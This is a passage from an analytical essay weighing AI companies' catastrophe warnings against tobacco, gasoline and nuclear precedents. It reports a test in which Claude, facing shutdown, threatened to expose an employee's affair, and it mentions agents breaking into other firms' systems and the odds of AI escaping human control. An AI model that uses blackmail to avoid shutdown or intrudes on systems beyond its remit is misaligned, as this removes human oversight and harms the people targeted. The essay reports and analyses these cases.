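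Zhao misreads the history. The physicists were mainly worried about nitrogen, and those who did the calculations seem to have dismissed the danger well before the test. Someone who wants AI companies to check for a danger before going ahead could cite the same episode. But Zhao's worry about governments doesn't depend on this mistake, and the hydrogen bomb is a better example of that worry. In 1950 Truman ordered preparations for production before anyone knew whether the bomb would work, and its advocates had only thin evidence of a Soviet project.

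### Seven points of comparison

In the table below, the third column names the historical case that comes closest to the AI companies on each feature.

| Feature | AI companies | Closest case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness about the danger | Leaders warn of catastrophe in public | H5N1: Fouchier called his virus very dangerous | Fouchier published his methods, while AI companies keep much of their research private |
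| Evidence of harm | Catastrophe is a forecast, but some harm to users is measurable | H5N1 for catastrophe, Instagram for users | Fouchier and his critics could start from the same accident records |
| Who bears the risk | Everyone, including people who never use AI | Fossil fuels | Warming builds up over decades |
| Belief before business | Some leaders described the danger before they had a company | Frisch and Peierls in 1940 | They had nothing to sell |
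| Who decides | The heads of a few companies | Instagram: Zuckerberg rejected the filter ban | Some AI leaders say they want governments to share the decision |
| Rivals | Several, often only months apart | The hydrogen bomb in 1949 | The Americans knew very little about the Soviet project |
| Outside rules | No federal law required safety tests in late 2025 | Leaded gasoline in 1925 | AI leaders are asking for rules |

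Cigarette companies are not the closest match on any of the seven points. The rules for AI are changing faster than the rules for leaded gasoline did. Axios reports that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, revealed in April 2026, pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry.

### Warning people and carrying on

AI and tobacco companies have treated embarrassing results differently. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at an invented company. The emails showed that someone was about to shut Claude down, and that the only employee who could prevent this was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him. Anthropic made this public, along with its finding that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies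 also resorted to blackmail. Anthropic says that Claude stopped doing so after the company made changes. Philip Morris, by contrast, made Victor DeNoble withdraw his paper on nicotine and closed his laboratory.

Anthropic still chooses which tests to publish and which outsiders get access to its models. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* mentions a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with the company.

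Even so, it is hard to accuse Amodei of hiding the possibility of catastrophe. The charge that he continues anyway is harder to answer. In *The Big Whine*, Baker (2026) imagines a fertilizer company that discovers its product causes cancer and could kill millions. He writes that the company should not only warn people but also shut down, and he thinks AI companies that believe their own warnings should do the same. The usual reply is the race argument, which depends on how rivals would respond.

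Warnings about AI are also less useful to the public than cigarette warnings are to smokers, because a smoker can quit but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that someone else builds. Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, complains that a few people collect the profits from AI while the public bears the risk. He jokingly asks whether anyone in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to Procter & Gamble. The Manhattan Project's scientists did not own shares in the bomb. AI leaders, however, would die in an extinction too, whereas a tobacco executive who doesn't smoke is fairly safe from his own product.

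AI also has benefits that cigarettes never had. Galloway cites a detection system that helped the Cleveland Clinic reduce deaths from sepsis by 41%. But a hospital can use such a system without anyone building superintelligence, much as chemists can make mirror molecules without making mirror bacteria. Benefits of this kind are a good reason to build some AI, but they do little to justify accepting the largest risks.

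Amodei admits that he has no mandate to accept those risks for everyone else. When the *60 Minutes* interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). An elected president at least made the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, though that didn't make the decision cautious. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, doubts that sensible regulation could come from the Trump administration either.

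### Waiting for evidence

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that much stronger action on AI might eventually be justified, but that this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". Robert Kehoe had taken a similar position on leaded gasoline, but unlike Kehoe, Amodei wanted some limited rules in the meantime. He also called for a slowdown eight months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs. But waiting for conclusive evidence is riskier when a catastrophe can happen only once, because the evidence might arrive too late.

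Other critics think the focus on catastrophe draws attention away from harm that people can already measure. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic has focused too much on possible disasters and too little on current problems such as ordinary chatbot errors. Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that talk of doomsday distracts people from the failure of American regulators. Both complaints could be right even if the risk of catastrophe is real. A company that is frank about the risk of extinction may still be evasive about how its chatbot affects unhappy teenagers, and on that subject the tobacco comparison could turn out to fit.

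Bode goes further and calls the extinction warnings "completely unsubstantiated". He treats them as predictions that software will gain human-level awareness, but most of the warnings don't depend on awareness. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, and no one has shown that the agents were aware of anything.

### Is the warning a sales pitch?

Cigarette companies played down a danger to keep their customers, whereas critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating one to attract money or favourable rules. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Baker suspects that they want to excite investors before selling shares to the public, and to get subsidies and protection from lawsuits. Fortune reports that Yann LeCun,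 a pioneer of modern AI, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports that Amodei was angry at what he called an "outrageous lie" by Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Alexander thinks all such stories are clearly false. Besides Amodei's early warnings, he points to worried people who have no AI company to promote. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, became a campaigner and said he regretted his life's work. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, and later estimated a 50% chance of doom soon after human-level AI. LeCun, meanwhile, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

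Alexander adds that a plot to profit from such warnings would be "incredibly dumb". The politics of 2026 support him, because a company that wanted mild rules and plenty of electricity took a considerable risk by frightening people. According to Galloway, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, with 20 years in prison for developers who break the ban. Voters in seven states also faced at least 16 local ballot measures on data centres.

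The critics' best answer is that warnings about AI can help the companies even if nobody planned it. Serazio argues that a warning can be both true and good advertising. Karpf accepts that the insiders believe what they say, but thinks the publicity helps the companies anyway. In his view, the insiders belong to a subculture whose members have talked one another into their fears. That theory fits badly with the survey Alexander cites, which found similar fears among researchers who were mostly academics.

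Even if the warnings are sincere, they may also help to sell AI, though the evidence for that is mixed. Serazio studied more than 70 commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so the companies apparently don't expect warnings of extinction to sell chatbots to households. Investors may react differently, but the companies were also releasing much better models when they gave the warnings, so it would be hard to tell how much investment the warnings attracted.

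It is easier to check who would gain from a given rule. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists what company leaders asked for in July 2026. Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help Chinese companies develop powerful models. These rules would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, and large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones. Huang had just organised a letter in favour of open models, which anyone can download and run, often on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI was among the companies he rallied to sign it, so the industry was not following a single plan. Both men's policies suited their businesses, so self-interest can't show which of them is right about the danger.

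For the critics, the Cold War is a better precedent than tobacco. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about American experts who publicly campaigned for arms control while privately working for weapons-makers. They gained power and money from a system that paid for developing weapons without deploying them. In such a system, people's fear of a weapon can help fund more research on it without anyone lying about the danger.

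The British politician Darren Jones told governments they must step in whether the warnings reflect real danger or "marketing hype", according to City AM. He is only partly right, because a government that thought the danger was mostly hype would want quite different rules from one that thought it was real.

### Why AI has no figure like Compton's

In 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Arthur Compton approved the Trinity test after putting the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million. The precedent is shaky because those odds are a garbled version of a figure from Pearl Buck's disputed article. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark himself put the threat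 from highly advanced AI at 90%. He wanted several companies to agree on a method, which would create political pressure to use it.

They have not agreed on one, partly because AI has nothing like the physics that Teller and his colleagues could use. The physicists could exaggerate every doubtful quantity and still find that the reaction would die out. Doing the same for superintelligence would make catastrophe look almost certain, while minimising every doubtful quantity would make it look almost impossible, and neither result would help a company decide what to do.

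Tegmark and his students tried to measure part of the problem by having weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in games. With the same gap in ability, the supervisors succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game but only about 9% of the time in a war game. Nobody knows which game, if any, resembles controlling a superintelligence. The companies would also have to agree on what to count, since Amodei's estimates include deliberate misuse while Tegmark's constant covers only loss of control. The true probability would change with every new safeguard or law.

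AI leaders who put the risk at 10% or 25% could at least publish the assumptions behind their estimates, as Fouchier and his critics did in the H5N1 dispute. The two sides never agreed on a number, but readers could see where they differed.

### When joining a race lowers the risk

Altman and Amodei both used a form of the race argument to justify founding a company. Suppose the head of a careful company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a rival leads the field, 10% if she leads it, and 1% if everyone stops. If she is sure to lead, entering the race cuts the risk by a third. But she may not win, and her entry may make the rival hurry. If she has only an even chance of leading, and her entry raises the risk if the rival leads to 20%, the overall risk is half of 10% plus half of 20%, or 15%, the same as if she had stayed out.

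Other assumptions give other answers:

| What happens | Her chance of leading | Risk if a rival leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays out | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| She enters and is sure to lead | 100% | Does not arise | 10% |
| She enters and the rival carries on as before | 50% | 15% | 12.5% |
| She enters and the rival hurries | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| She is one of four equal competitors, who all hurry | 25% | 20% | 17.5% |
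| She enters and the rival copies her safety practices | 50% | 12% | 11% |
| Everyone stops | Does not arise | Does not arise | 1% |

The case with four competitors matters because Altman, Musk and Amodei could each expect to be the careful leader, but at most one of them could be right. Amodei's claim that rivals copy Anthropic's practices resembles the 11% case. To judge that claim, outsiders would need to know how much safer the copying makes rivals, and whether the added safety outweighs the extra speed that he admits a leading company causes.

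Staying out looks better if it might persuade everyone to stop. But a leading company might make that more likely by taking part, because people listen to it. Amodei's rivals quickly endorsed his call to slow down, and they would probably have paid less attention to an outsider.

In this example, the careful company should stop if its rival stops, because a 1% risk is better than a 10% risk. Axios calls the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whether or not the other stops, but these risks alone don't make it one. The race becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if the companies or countries also care enough about money, power or getting ahead of each other. To stop, a company that cared only about survival would mainly need proof that the others had stopped.

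A great deal of money depends on AI. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, whereas CFCs made up about 2% of DuPont's sales when it decided to give them up.

People can be terrified and still accept the race argument. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) looks through Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons its makers continued. James Chadwick, who later led the British team on the Manhattan Project, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would inevitably build a bomb. He started taking sleeping pills, and in 1969 he said he didn't think he had missed a night since. He was speaking 28 years later, but he described a nightly habit, which is more specific than most remembered fears.

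Tallarita also describes people who accept that a catastrophe is possible without really believing that it will happen. He includes himself, because he has worried about AI since 2015 without changing how he lives. Coxon described many of his former colleagues at OpenAI in much the same way. Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is possible, someone will almost certainly build it. One weapon that governments did build is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the fact that scientists have so far held back from making mirror bacteria counts against it.

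### The case against nuclear analogies

Gibbons notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025, and thinks such comparisons are leading policy astray. Gibbons does accept one parallel. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can be similarly alone in deciding to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear weapon kills directly, whereas a released model does much of its harm later, when other people misuse it. Two experts whom Gibbons quotes argue that releasing a powerful, improvable technology to the public has no equivalent with nuclear weapons.

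*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual objections to the comparison are that AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

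The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals will see an AI agreement as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. This poses a problem for Amodei, who wants to slow the AI race but also to tighten controls on chips for China.

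Objections to nuclear analogies are strongest against proposals to copy a nuclear institution. They matter less when comparing people's decisions, since Bethe and Amodei could face similar choices about very different machines. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues that the Manhattan Project shows scientists have considerable influence, and therefore responsibility. But by 1945 the bomb's scientists had little influence, partly because they had to keep their objections secret. AI researchers can object in public, as Coxon did, although the dismissals at OpenAI may discourage some of them.
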